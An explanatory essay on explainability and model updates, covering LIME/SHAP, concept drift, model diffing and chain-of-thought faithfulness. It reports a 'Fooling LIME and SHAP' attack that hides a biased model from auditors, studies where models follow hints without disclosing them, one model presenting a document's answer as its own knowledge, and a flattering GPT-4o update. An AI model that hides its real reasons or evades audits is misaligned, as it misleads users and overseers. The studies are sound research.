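A developer can also change a model's explanations without changing its decisions, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs, which often don't resemble any real person. A dishonest developer can therefore train a second classifier to recognise these inputs, and build a system that uses a biased model for real people but switches to a harmless one when it detects an artificial input.

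Slack and colleagues built such systems for three datasets: 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models based every decision on race in the first two and on gender in the third. According to the paper's introduction, standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag that attribute as important in any test case.

A bank could use an openly biased model in March and add this disguise in April. If the detector works perfectly, every real applicant would get the same decision as before. An auditor who compared the explanations from the two months would see race disappear from the list of reasons and might wrongly conclude that the bank had removed the bias.

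The attack requires bad intent, and researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). But the weakness it exploits could also affect an honest bank. Training data barely constrain how a model treats combinations of features that never occur in real applicants, so retraining may change its behaviour there arbitrarily. That change could appear in LIME and SHAP explanations even if it affected no one's loan.

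### When methods disagree

Analysts often use more than one explanation method and have to decide what to do when the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered disagreement. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

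Only one of the 25 thought the raw numbers from different methods were directly comparable. Instead, they compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures such as feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If one method's top three are debt, income and age, and another's are debt, income and employment, their feature agreement is two thirds.

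One study compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models, and found that their explanations often disagreed. It then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. In June, LIME gives our applicant weights of about 2 for income and 1 for history, while SHAP gives both features 0. LIME estimates the effect of a small change in each feature, and SHAP measures how far each one moved her score from the average. But if the bank used SHAP in March and switched to LIME in June, its stated reasons would change because of the switch, which has nothing to do with the loan.

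*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This could make analysts' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti that compared explanations with known correct answers. Some methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight, and Guidotti concluded that a surrogate's close match to a model's predictions could be a misleading sign of quality.

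### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

Our applicant's June chart has a zero for income, although an income of 4 would get her the loan. The SHAP value is exact, and it is zero because her income is average. It does not measure the effect of a higher income, so she could reasonably but wrongly conclude that earning more would not help.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result about this kind of inference for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear, roughly, if features that do not interact each get the attribution they would get on their own. The theorem also requires a "mildly rich" class of models, which excludes very simple ones.

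Under these conditions, and without strong further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, nobody can conclude that the attributions will help a user predict the model's behaviour on a changed input better than random guessing. The paper applies this result to advising people how to get a different decision and to detecting features that a model should not be using. It shows that even for very simple models, these methods lead to wrong inferences with significant probability.

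A model with one feature, income, shows why. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Two models can produce the same two scores, and therefore the same attribution, even if earning slightly more would raise her score under one model and lower it under the other. She can't tell from the attribution which of the two models scored her.

The bank could answer her question by running the model with a higher income, as a counterfactual explanation does. The theorem implies that an attribution can't substitute for that run unless the bank can justify stronger assumptions about its model or data, but it doesn't show that attributions are false.

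### Exact explanations and readable models

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that post hoc explanations can only approximate a model's reasoning and may therefore be rationalisations. This is a fair warning about a surrogate fitted to a deep network, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc explanation. The SHAP values in the table above are exact, and a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of the model even if it is incomplete.

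The number of values of v that the exact Shapley formula needs doubles with each added feature, from four with two features to 32,768 with 15. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all large cases. A common version, Kernel SHAP, therefore approximates the values, using simplifying assumptions such as independent features.

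When features are not independent, the analyst also has to decide what the explanation is for. Suppose a model calculates a score as 3 × income and ignores history, but every applicant's history equals their income. The average applicant has 2 for both and ours has 3, so her score is 3 points above average. If the software treats the features as independent, income gets all 3 points. If it follows Lundberg and Lee's definition strictly, learning her history is as informative as learning her income, so each gets 1.5. The first answer is better for someone asking which inputs the model uses, and the second for someone asking what the bank could predict from her history alone.

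Another option is to avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The bank's formulas are an ideal case. Subtracting the old formula from the new one gives −income, so the update lowered every applicant's score by as many points as their income. No separate method has to estimate this, and applicants can check it by hand.

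Readable models have drawbacks. Krishna and colleagues point out that complex models such as deep networks are often more accurate, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a linear model is hard to understand if hundreds of features contribute. For a lender with a few dozen sensible features, it seems reasonable to train both kinds and measure how much less accurate the readable one is. That comparison won't help with a chatbot, because no readable model of similar ability exists.

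The reasons for a readable model's decisions can also be unstable. If each customer's savings equal their income, a model that scores 3 × income and one that scores 3 × savings will give each customer the same result. Retraining might replace the first model with the second. The main reason for each decision would then change from income to savings, and both explanations would be faithful.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this problem. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. The paper proves that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. It proposes averaging attributions over many trained models, which gives correlated features more equal shares but does not fully rank them against each other. This would spare customers meaningless changes in the reasons they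 are given, but the averaged explanation would no longer exactly describe the model that made the decision.

### When only the explainer changes

Explanations can also change when neither the model nor the applicant has. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different weights.

Two runs of LIME can even give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Suppose LIME is given only the old model's decisions, not its scores. In March our applicant scores 11, and the bank approves anyone with at least 10. In one run, LIME happens to try an income of 2, which leads to a refusal, and a history of 1, which still leads to an approval, so only income seems to matter. In another run, it tries an income of 2.8, which leads to an approval, and a history of 0.5, which leads to a refusal, so only history seems to matter.

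Real runs use far more than two probes, which averages out much of this noise. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing test and describe the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives nearby samples more weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

SHAP attributions can also change when the reference data changes. Suppose the bank keeps its old model and our applicant's details stay the same, but the average income of applicants rises from 2 to 2.5. Her score is still 11, but the base value rises from 8 to 9.5 and her income attribution halves from 3 to 1.5. The new attribution is correct as a comparison with the new average, but it would be wrong to tell her that the model now gives less weight to income.

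Before comparing March with June, analysts can run the explainer repeatedly on the unchanged March model to see how much its results vary. A difference between the months means little if it is no larger than this variation. Analysts should also use the same reference data for both months. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it also repeats any chance error in the explanation.

### When advice expires

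A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a past decision, and that description stays true even if the model later changes. People also take the explanation as advice about the next decision. Wachter and colleagues say this second use depends on the model staying much the same, or on a bank, for instance, keeping it "artificially frozen" for an applicant.

Suppose that under the old model the bank refuses a man with an income of 2 and a history of 1, who scores 7. It tells him that an income of 3 would have been enough, because 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. He raises his income to 3 and applies again, but by then the bank has installed the new model, which gives him 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. He has the same score as before, even though he did what the bank suggested, and now needs an income of 4.5 to reach 10.

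His case isn't unusual in this example, because searching for the smallest sufficient change produces advice that only just reaches the cut-off. Applicants who follow it exactly score 10 under the old model and 10 minus their income under the new one, so the new model refuses any of them who have an income. Raising the cut-off from 10 to 11 would also have meant refusing all of them. If the bank had made its rules more generous, the advice would still have worked, though some people would have done more than they needed to.

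With a real model, the failure rate depends on how far the boundary moves and how much margin people have. Ferrario and Hatherley cite several works from 2020 to 2023 on how counterfactual explanations and advice lose validity when models change. Stefanowski raises the same concern about data that change over time, where explanations made for a fixed model can become outdated or misleading.

The bank could recommend a safety margin, but the man would have needed an income of 4.5 to pass under both models, 50% more than the bank first suggested. If the bank had never changed the model, the extra effort would have been wasted. To set a margin, the bank also needs some idea of which changes are likely, and it may not have one when it gives the advice.

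Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise the better decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This moves the risk from the applicant to the lender. The promise could be costly if the lender changed its model because the old one approved people who didn't repay, so a short period would be easier to defend than an open-ended one. Without such a promise, the lender should at least say which version of the model the advice comes from and that the advice may stop applying.

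Even if the model stays the same, the result isn't guaranteed, because people rarely change one feature at a time. The man raised his income by changing jobs, and a model that also used length of employment might have given him a lower score for it. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual can include several changes at once, but the bank would have to anticipate which changes are likely to happen together.

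They also recommend computing counterfactuals when the decision is made or archiving a copy of the model, because models get replaced. If the bank has overwritten the March model without keeping a copy, it can still explain the June refusal, but it can't test how the March model would have treated the applicant's June details.

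## Explaining the difference between two versions

Most models are harder to understand than the bank's two formulas, so after an update, people who rely on a model may get a different answer to the same question and be unable to find out why.

### Update opacity

Developers update models partly because the world they were trained on changes. A hospital might replace its record-keeping software, so the same facts would reach a diagnostic model in a different format. Or a celebrity might announce that they have a rare illness, and many more patients would come in worried that they have it too. Hatherley calls such cases dataset shift. Retraining on newer data is a common remedy, but it doesn't improve every answer. Extra data can lower a model's overall accuracy, and even the order of the training examples can substantially change the result.

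In Hatherley's main example, a doctor enters inputs a, b and c into a diagnostic system and gets diagnosis x, which she accepts. The developer then updates the system. The doctor sees a second patient, whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect. She enters a, b and c again, and the system gives diagnosis y.

A doctor who sees a diagnosis change after an update can't assume the new one is right. Suppose the update raised accuracy from 90% to 92% over 1,000 test patients by correcting 50 wrong diagnoses and replacing 30 right ones with wrong ones. The new version is right for only 50 of the 80 patients whose diagnosis changed, or 62.5%. Her patient's diagnosis also changed, so 62.5% is a better guide for her than 92%. She may also have her own opinion, which she now has to weigh against two conflicting outputs whose reasoning she can't inspect.

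Hatherley separates her problem from two older ones, which he takes from the philosopher Anders Søgaard:

- **Training opacity:** experts cannot say how the training data produced the numbers inside the model.
- **Inference opacity:** experts cannot say why the model gives output y for input x.
- **Update opacity:** experts cannot say why the current version gives y for input x when an earlier version gave z for the same input.

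He treats update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity, because it also concerns how inputs lead to outputs. But an update can be explainable even when the model's inferences are not. Suppose the developer leaves an opaque model unchanged and adds a rule that refers every patient over 75 to a specialist. Anyone can explain why an 80-year-old now gets a referral, even though neither version's diagnoses can be fully explained.

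The definition also holds the input fixed, so it covers only part of what many users complain about. Our loan applicant's question, for instance, involves both an update and a fall in her income.

### Can explanations of single versions explain an update?

Hatherley argues that ordinary post hoc explanations, such as feature attributions, can't reduce update opacity. His argument has two stated premises and needs a third:

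1. A post hoc explanation describes how one version of a model behaves.
2. A question about an update concerns the difference between two versions.
3. An account of one version can't explain how it differs from another.

An obvious objection is that the bank could explain both versions and compare the results. It could even skip the separate explanations. If f₁ is the old model and f₂ the new one, then d(x) = f₂(x) − f₁(x) is also a function of the applicant's details, and analysts can apply LIME or SHAP to it like any other model. (Where the outputs are diagnoses, which nobody can subtract, they can instead explain a function that returns "same" or "different".)

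For the bank, d(x) is minus the applicant's income. If the average income is 2 and an applicant earns 3, SHAP gives the difference a base value of −2 and attributes the remaining −1 to her income. Subtracting her two separate SHAP explanations gives the same figures, as long as both use her current details and the same reference data. The first premise therefore describes how people normally use these tools, but they can use them differently.

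The objection has a practical weakness because it depends on someone having kept the old version. A doctor usually has no copy of last spring's model, and the vendor may not have one either. Saved inputs and outputs help, but only with patients like those the old version was used on.

Subtracting two approximations can also produce a poor approximation of the difference. Suppose each version has a simple surrogate that matches its decisions for 95% of patients, while the two versions disagree with each other for only 3%. The surrogates' mistakes could easily outnumber the real changes. Comparing the surrogates might then show changes that never happened and miss real ones.

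Analysts can reduce this problem by testing both versions on the same altered inputs, so that some errors cancel out, or by fitting a single surrogate to the difference between the versions. In either case, they should check the result on the patients whose diagnoses changed, because a surrogate that always predicts "no change" would be right for 97% of patients here without explaining any of the changed diagnoses.

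Hatherley accepts that post hoc methods built for bi-factual questions could help significantly. He worries that they would only approximate the change, encourage overconfidence and give busy people more to read. These are reasons to test such explanations carefully, but they don't show that post hoc methods can't explain an update. His argument therefore succeeds only against explanations of the current version alone.

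### The double-standard objection

It might seem unfair to demand that an AI system explain changes in its behaviour when human experts often change their minds without announcing it. A specialist can give contradictory advice when asked the same question a year later. Medical guidelines change too, and doctors who follow them may not know why.

Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, recommendations about protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left many doctors confused and distrustful. He also thinks that changes in machine-learning systems deserve more concern than changes in people, because a small update can change a model's outputs dramatically, one model can affect millions of decisions, and users tend to defer to automated advice.

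Hatherley also replies that a patient can ask a specialist what changed, whereas the doctor in his example can't question the diagnostic system. This contrast is fair for a system that only outputs a diagnosis, but weaker for a chatbot, which will readily answer such a question. The comparison with people now depends on whether the chatbot's answer is accurate. Hatherley assumes, without offering evidence, that experts can usually report why their advice changed.

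The argument from scale doesn't depend on how well anyone explains themselves. If one specialist changes her mind for a bad reason, her colleagues may disagree and her patients can seek a second opinion, but if a vendor updates a system used in 200 hospitals, that opinion may come from the same system.

### Opaque to whom?

Hatherley's definition is about what experts can say when they inspect a model. Ferrario and Hatherley instead ask whether a particular user can get and use the relevant information, given their role, knowledge and available time. On this view, an update that is clear to the engineer who made it can still be opaque to the doctor who uses the updated model.

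Their example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep monitoring them. When the system has been in use for eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners slightly alters the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold, and the system's overall performance improves a little. But it recommends transfer more often than before for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and borderline cases change category more often.

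Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about this shift keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that this doctor knew enough about the update to act on it.

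A technical comparison of the two versions would not have helped her, because she had no time to read one and an engineer's account of shifted weights would have meant little to her. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore set a more modest standard for being able to "say why" an output changed. A user needs to understand enough to identify the main basis of the change, communicate it and act on it, but not the full mechanism.

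This standard is realistic, but under it a description is easily confused with an explanation. If the doctor reads in a notice that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, she knows to take more care with those patients. She still doesn't know whether the new recommendation is better for the patient in front of her, which was the original problem in Hatherley's example. To judge that, she would need to know something about why the behaviour changed, such as that the retraining data contained mostly images from the upgraded scanners.

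### Explaining how the data changed

In the stroke example, the data changed before the model did. Researchers call such a change drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes several tasks in studying it. Detection establishes whether and when the data changed, localisation finds which cases the change affected, and explanation describes the change in terms people can understand.

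*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for explaining drift. They train a model to predict when each piece of data was collected, then explain how that model makes its predictions. If the data haven't changed over time, the model can do no better than guess. If it does better, the features it relies on are the ones that changed.

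Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications in March and 1,000 in June, and 300 of the March applications and 600 of the June ones come from people with an income below 2. A low-income application then has a two-thirds chance (600/900) of being from June, compared with one half for applications in general. If credit histories have the same distribution in both months at every income level, they don't help date an application. An explanation of the dating model would therefore attribute its predictions to income.

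The method works because of Bayes' theorem. For a group of records A and a period W,

P(A | W) = [P(A) / P(W)] × P(W | A).

The left side is how common the group is in that period, which is what drift changes. Neither term in the brackets measures how data and time are related, so all the information about drift is in P(W | A), the quantity that the dating model estimates. For low-income applications in June, the formula gives (0.45 / 0.5) × 2/3 = 0.6, which matches the 600 applications out of 1,000.

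The same idea could help with a model update when nobody has kept the old model. Suppose the bank saved its decisions along with the applicants' details. If the bank refused someone with an income of 3 and a history of 2, that record must be from June, because the old model approved everyone with those details. If the records are easier to date using both the details and the decisions than using the details alone, the bank's rule has probably changed. This inference is safe only if the records include every input the model used, because a change in an unrecorded input could look like a new rule.

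Hinder and colleagues tested their method on data with planted changes. They altered one to five features partway through streams of 1,000 records, repeated this 200 times and scored how well each method ranked the altered features above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a small neural network as the dating model and a standard measure of feature importance, the average score was 0.95 when they set one feature to zero and 0.77 when they set five to zero.

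The method had more trouble when a feature's values were shuffled among the records, which keeps the same values but breaks their connection with other features. With one shuffled feature, the neural network scored only 0.59, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.84. A linear model with the same importance measure did no better than chance across these tests. With a poor dating model, the method can therefore miss a real change.

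Hinder and colleagues added faults to two pressure sensors in a simulated water network. The method identified both, with some delay, even though the readings also varied with customers' demand for water.

### Showing examples of the change

A list of important features doesn't show how those features changed. Hinder and colleagues imagine a zoo webcam pointed at an enclosure where keepers have replaced red foxes with grey ones. If an explanation highlights a fox in an old picture, a viewer can't tell whether the foxes changed colour or disappeared. A counterfactual explanation would show the old picture beside a copy in which the red fox is replaced by a grey one. The model that predicts which period a picture comes from would assign this copy to the later period.

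They built a version of this with photographs of foxes, dogs, cats and other animals. The software did mainly change the foxes' fur colour and left their posture nearly the same. But the image generator they used already represented different kinds of animal, and they question whether the method would work as well for changes that don't match such categories.

An earlier paper, Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, gives a way to choose which examples to show. It measures how strongly a record x points to one period with

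i(x) = 1 − H(pₓ) / log n,

where n is the number of periods, pₓ gives the probability that x came from each of them, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A record that could equally well be from either month scores 0, and one that must be from June scores 1. The low-income applications above, with their two-thirds chance of being from June, score only about 0.08. The method then favours records that are both revealing and common, so that it doesn't present a freak case as typical.

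Hinder and Hammer applied this to Australian electricity data from before and after 2 May 1997, when a new national market let states trade power. The examples showed changes in demand in the state of Victoria and in the amount of power transferred between states, but not in Victoria's prices. This fits the history, but the records from before the reform contained constants in place of real values for all three features. The method may therefore have found a change in record-keeping as much as a change in the market.

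*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025) comes closer to explaining a change in the model itself. It groups similar cases, finds a change in their features that would alter the model's decision for each group, and compares that change before and after drift. For people like the man whose advice from the bank expired, the extra income needed rose from 1 to 2.5. This comparison shows how the update moved the decision boundary for people in a given position. The paper also measures how the data shifted and where the two models disagree, which helps to separate a change in applicants from a change in the rule.

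### Causes within the data

A feature can help a model date a record even if the change did not begin with that feature. Suppose a factory closes in April, and many local people lose income and then go into debt. Both income and debt now differ between the March and June applications, but a model trained to tell the two months apart might rely mainly on debt. An analyst who read its explanation could wrongly conclude that people had started borrowing more freely.

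In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) try to find where the change entered. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects and include time as a variable. Nothing in the data causes time to pass, so no arrow points to it. In the factory example, one arrow runs from time to income and another from income to debt.

Komnick and colleagues then look for a "drift-reversing intervention", a set of features that someone could control to make the data look as they did in an earlier period. Here the set is income alone, because restoring people's March incomes would also restore their March debts, while paying off the debts would leave the incomes low. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, any such set must include every feature that time affects directly. Those features, together with everything else in the graph that influences them,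 are always enough.

The graph is hard to get right. Usually nobody can run the experiments that would establish it, so software has to infer it from the data, which depends on assumptions such as that all the relevant variables were measured. Even a correct graph can't identify causes that aren't in the data. The factory isn't one of the bank's features, so the arrow from time to income only means that something outside the records lowered people's incomes.

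### Comparing versions of a language model

An update might change a chatbot's tone, caution, accuracy, tendency to ask questions or many other traits, and nobody knows in advance which to measure. Researchers have therefore used language models to look for the differences.

In one pipeline, both versions answer the same set of prompts, and a language model lists the differences it finds in each pair of answers. The software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence, such as "the new version more often recommends seeing a doctor". Finally, a language model marks which answers each summary fits.

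The last step is to count how often the summary fits each version's answers. If it fits 60 of 500 old answers and 140 of 500 new ones, the rate has risen from 12% to 28%, far more than chance would normally produce. But if developers test 100 proposed differences at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear significant by chance even if nothing changed. To guard against this, they can test the summaries on new prompts. They can also compare two runs of the old version to see how many differences come from random sampling alone.

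A variant of this approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something people can name, such as apologies or medical advice. Researchers run both versions' answers through a third model, record which features become active and look for those that are more common in one version's answers. This makes the search depend less on which differences a language model happens to pick out, but somebody still has to label the features and may label them wrongly.

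*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the two approaches. It judged the differences they found by whether they held for new data and by how interesting and abstract they were. An improved version of the simpler language-model pipeline performed about as well as the autoencoder method and typically found more abstract differences. This favours the simpler pipeline for explaining an update to users, since "more cautious about health" is more useful to them than a list of phrases.

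*VERBA* (2025) gives a language model samples of two models' behaviour and has it describe how they differ. Its tests used conventional machine-learning models, so it is more relevant to the bank than to a chatbot. Some pairs of decision trees differed by at most 5% in performance but behaved differently in 20–25% of cases. To evaluate descriptions of such differences, the paper measured whether they helped a reader predict what the models would do. This is a good standard, but the reader was simulated. The descriptions reached up to 80% accuracy, and about 90% when the language model also received information about the trees' structure.

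*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) works at a much finer scale. It finds kinds of words in context that one language model predicts better than another, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were". Engineers might use this to find weaknesses that an average score hides. A user who wants to know why a chatbot stopped answering a medical question would learn little from it, because a model can predict text better without a noticeable difference in how it behaves in conversation.

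### From a difference to its cause

All these methods describe how data or behaviour differ, but none identifies which change in training was responsible. A comparison of GPT-4o before and after its April 2025 update could have shown that the new version flattered people more, but not how much of this came from the new reward signal. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train and compare further versions, each leaving out one of the update's several changes.

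Anthropic engineers did something similar with Claude Code by removing lines from its system prompt one at a time. This was practical because a prompt is quick to edit. Retraining a large model for every suspected cause could be extremely expensive, and the results would be harder to interpret because training is opaque. Even reordering the same data can produce a different model.

Sometimes it is easier to find the reason for a change in the developer's records. In the stroke example, the provider knew that it had retrained the model because of the scanner firmware. Comparing outputs would not have revealed this reason. But the records alone would not have shown that the update affected elderly patients in particular, so a good explanation would need both the records and the comparison.

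There is also little evidence that such explanations help the people who need them. Hinder and colleagues argue that explaining drift could help lay people understand why a model needs updating, but they tested whether their method recovered changes they had deliberately introduced, not whether people understood the results. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing update notices to future work. A direct test would be to give doctors a description of an update and measure whether they became better at recognising when the new version was wrong.

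## The reasons language models give when their answers change

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers introduced this to make answers more accurate, since a model that works through a problem in writing can build on its earlier steps. People also read the text as an explanation, because it is in ordinary language and usually leads up to the answer, like a student's working in an exam.

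Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, show how a model's written reasoning can mislead. In their example, an AI diagnostic assistant writes 11 steps about a man with a kidney injury. One step mentions a raised count of certain white blood cells, which a doctor would naturally assume contributed to the diagnosis. To test this assumption, they gave 486 medical questions to Claude Opus 4.6 and deleted one step at a time from its reasoning. The answer changed less than 2% of the time. If the diagnosis later changed, a doctor who compared the two sets of reasoning might blame a blood count that had affected neither diagnosis.

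### The hint test

The standard test of a model's stated reasoning checks whether it explains a change in the model's answer. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The question and the model are the same both times, so the hint is the difference that should appear in the reasoning.

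In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a method for testing whether models disclose what changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert, and that the models followed these cues without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

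Both models are now old, and two is a small sample. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and another that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation. Three others placed an answer key in tags around the question, described what an automated grader expected, or claimed that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. These five hints switched the model's answer 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint, and the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict it well.

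The type of hint mattered too. Texts acknowledged the unauthorised answer in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and the supposed previous answer in only 35.5%. The previous-answer hint is the closest to ordinary use, because people often remind a chatbot of what it told them last time.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. Young also scored the same cases by searching for telltale phrases and sending the rest to a panel of three language models. This raised the overall rate from Claude Sonnet 4's 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer relied on him. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. A single figure for how often models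 hide their reasons would therefore mean little.

Some of the switches may also have been due to chance. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and even at a temperature of zero, a model that gave two answers nearly equal probability could have switched between them even without the hint. Asking every question twice without a hint would have shown how often this happens.

Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, a user is less likely to learn the reason for a change when the new answer is better.

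### Hidden reasoning and displayed answers

Some products show users the reasoning text, some show a summary of it and others show only the final answer. Young searched reasoning texts and final answers for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

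In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint:

| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint words in the reasoning** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No hint words in the reasoning** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, then, someone who read only the answer would have missed a clue that was in the reasoning.

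Young describes this pattern as models suppressing what they had acknowledged, but a simpler explanation is that the reasoning texts were long. They typically ran to thousands of tokens, so a word from the list had far more chances to appear in them than in the answers, and the list contained common words such as "source" and "evaluation". The prompt also told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to explain it. A short answer that leaves out the hint is not a false explanation, and a user who asked for reasons might have got a different result.

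The figure for summaries could be anywhere between these two. A summary includes only some of the reasoning, chosen by whoever or whatever writes it. Young's papers do not test summaries, so a user who sees one cannot assume that the 87.5% applies to it.

### When an answer flips

A chatbot may have to choose between a document and what it learned in training, and its choice can change with the wording of the request. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested whether the chatbot's stated reasoning also changes. The study used 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, each with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. It tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice because each ran with and without hidden reasoning.

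The main comparison used the obscure questions under two prompts. In the first, the conversation contained an earlier answer from the model, and the user then reported finding a source that contradicted it. The second told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. When a model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and gave the correct answer under the other, the two responses formed a flip pair. There were 71 flip pairs, about a fifth of the pairs compared.

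Software then converted each reasoning text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction.

| Reasoning texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.140 |

The texts were therefore almost as similar when the answer flipped as when it stayed the same. In one pair, the question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document claimed he was a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Under one prompt, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the document. Under the other, it noted that the claim did not fit what it knew, and rejected the document.

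The comet appears in both texts, so by Lipton's Difference Condition it cannot explain why the answer flipped. A user who has both texts can ignore the shared parts and look at the last sentence. With only the second text, the user may think the comet was the reason.

GPT-4o was the exception, with texts that were less similar by 0.132 when the answer flipped (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.188). Jeripity Venkata read five of its 12 flip pairs and found specific factual claims in the texts under the first prompt and expressions of uncertainty under the second. For the three models with hidden reasoning, that reasoning was also less similar across flips than the text shown to users (0.709 against 0.787), although Gemini accounted for nearly all of the gap.

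Each response also included a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and Gemini gave itself a 5 in 91% of its responses. On obscure questions, ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Ratings also tended to be lower when the model accepted the document. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should watch the confidence ratings and not the arguments. Watching the ratings may help with thousands of responses, but the signal is too weak to explain a single answer to a user.

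For obscure questions under two of the three prompts, Claude's confidence had a substantial correlation with its decisions (−0.587). The two seemed unrelated when all three prompts were pooled, and Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's ratings followed the wording of the instructions and not its knowledge. But the third prompt told models to answer only from the document, so a high rating there meant confidence in the document.

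The study is a single-author preprint with only 3 to 13 flip pairs per model, too few to conclude that the other models' reasoning doesn't change. One prompt was a conversation and the other a single message, so they differed in format as well as in what they asked. Claude ran at a temperature of 1, so some of its flips may have been due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the software removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. This is a reasonable way to test whether the argument changed, but the prompts differed in how they treated the document and the model's own knowledge, so the removed phrases might have shown a user why the answer flipped. The similarity score also reflects a text's subject more than its conclusion, so "Seki was a politician" and "Seki was not a politician" would probably score as very similar. The study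 therefore gives good evidence that much of a reasoning text is background that stays the same, but it doesn't show whether the rest gives the true cause.

A separate check looked for responses that gave the document's answer but presented it as independent knowledge. The rate was 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick and between 3.6% and 6.2% for the other models, though about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms. In one correctly flagged case, a document placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama took its answer from the document but claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska. According to Jeripity Venkata, no such village exists.

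### Three definitions of a faithful reason

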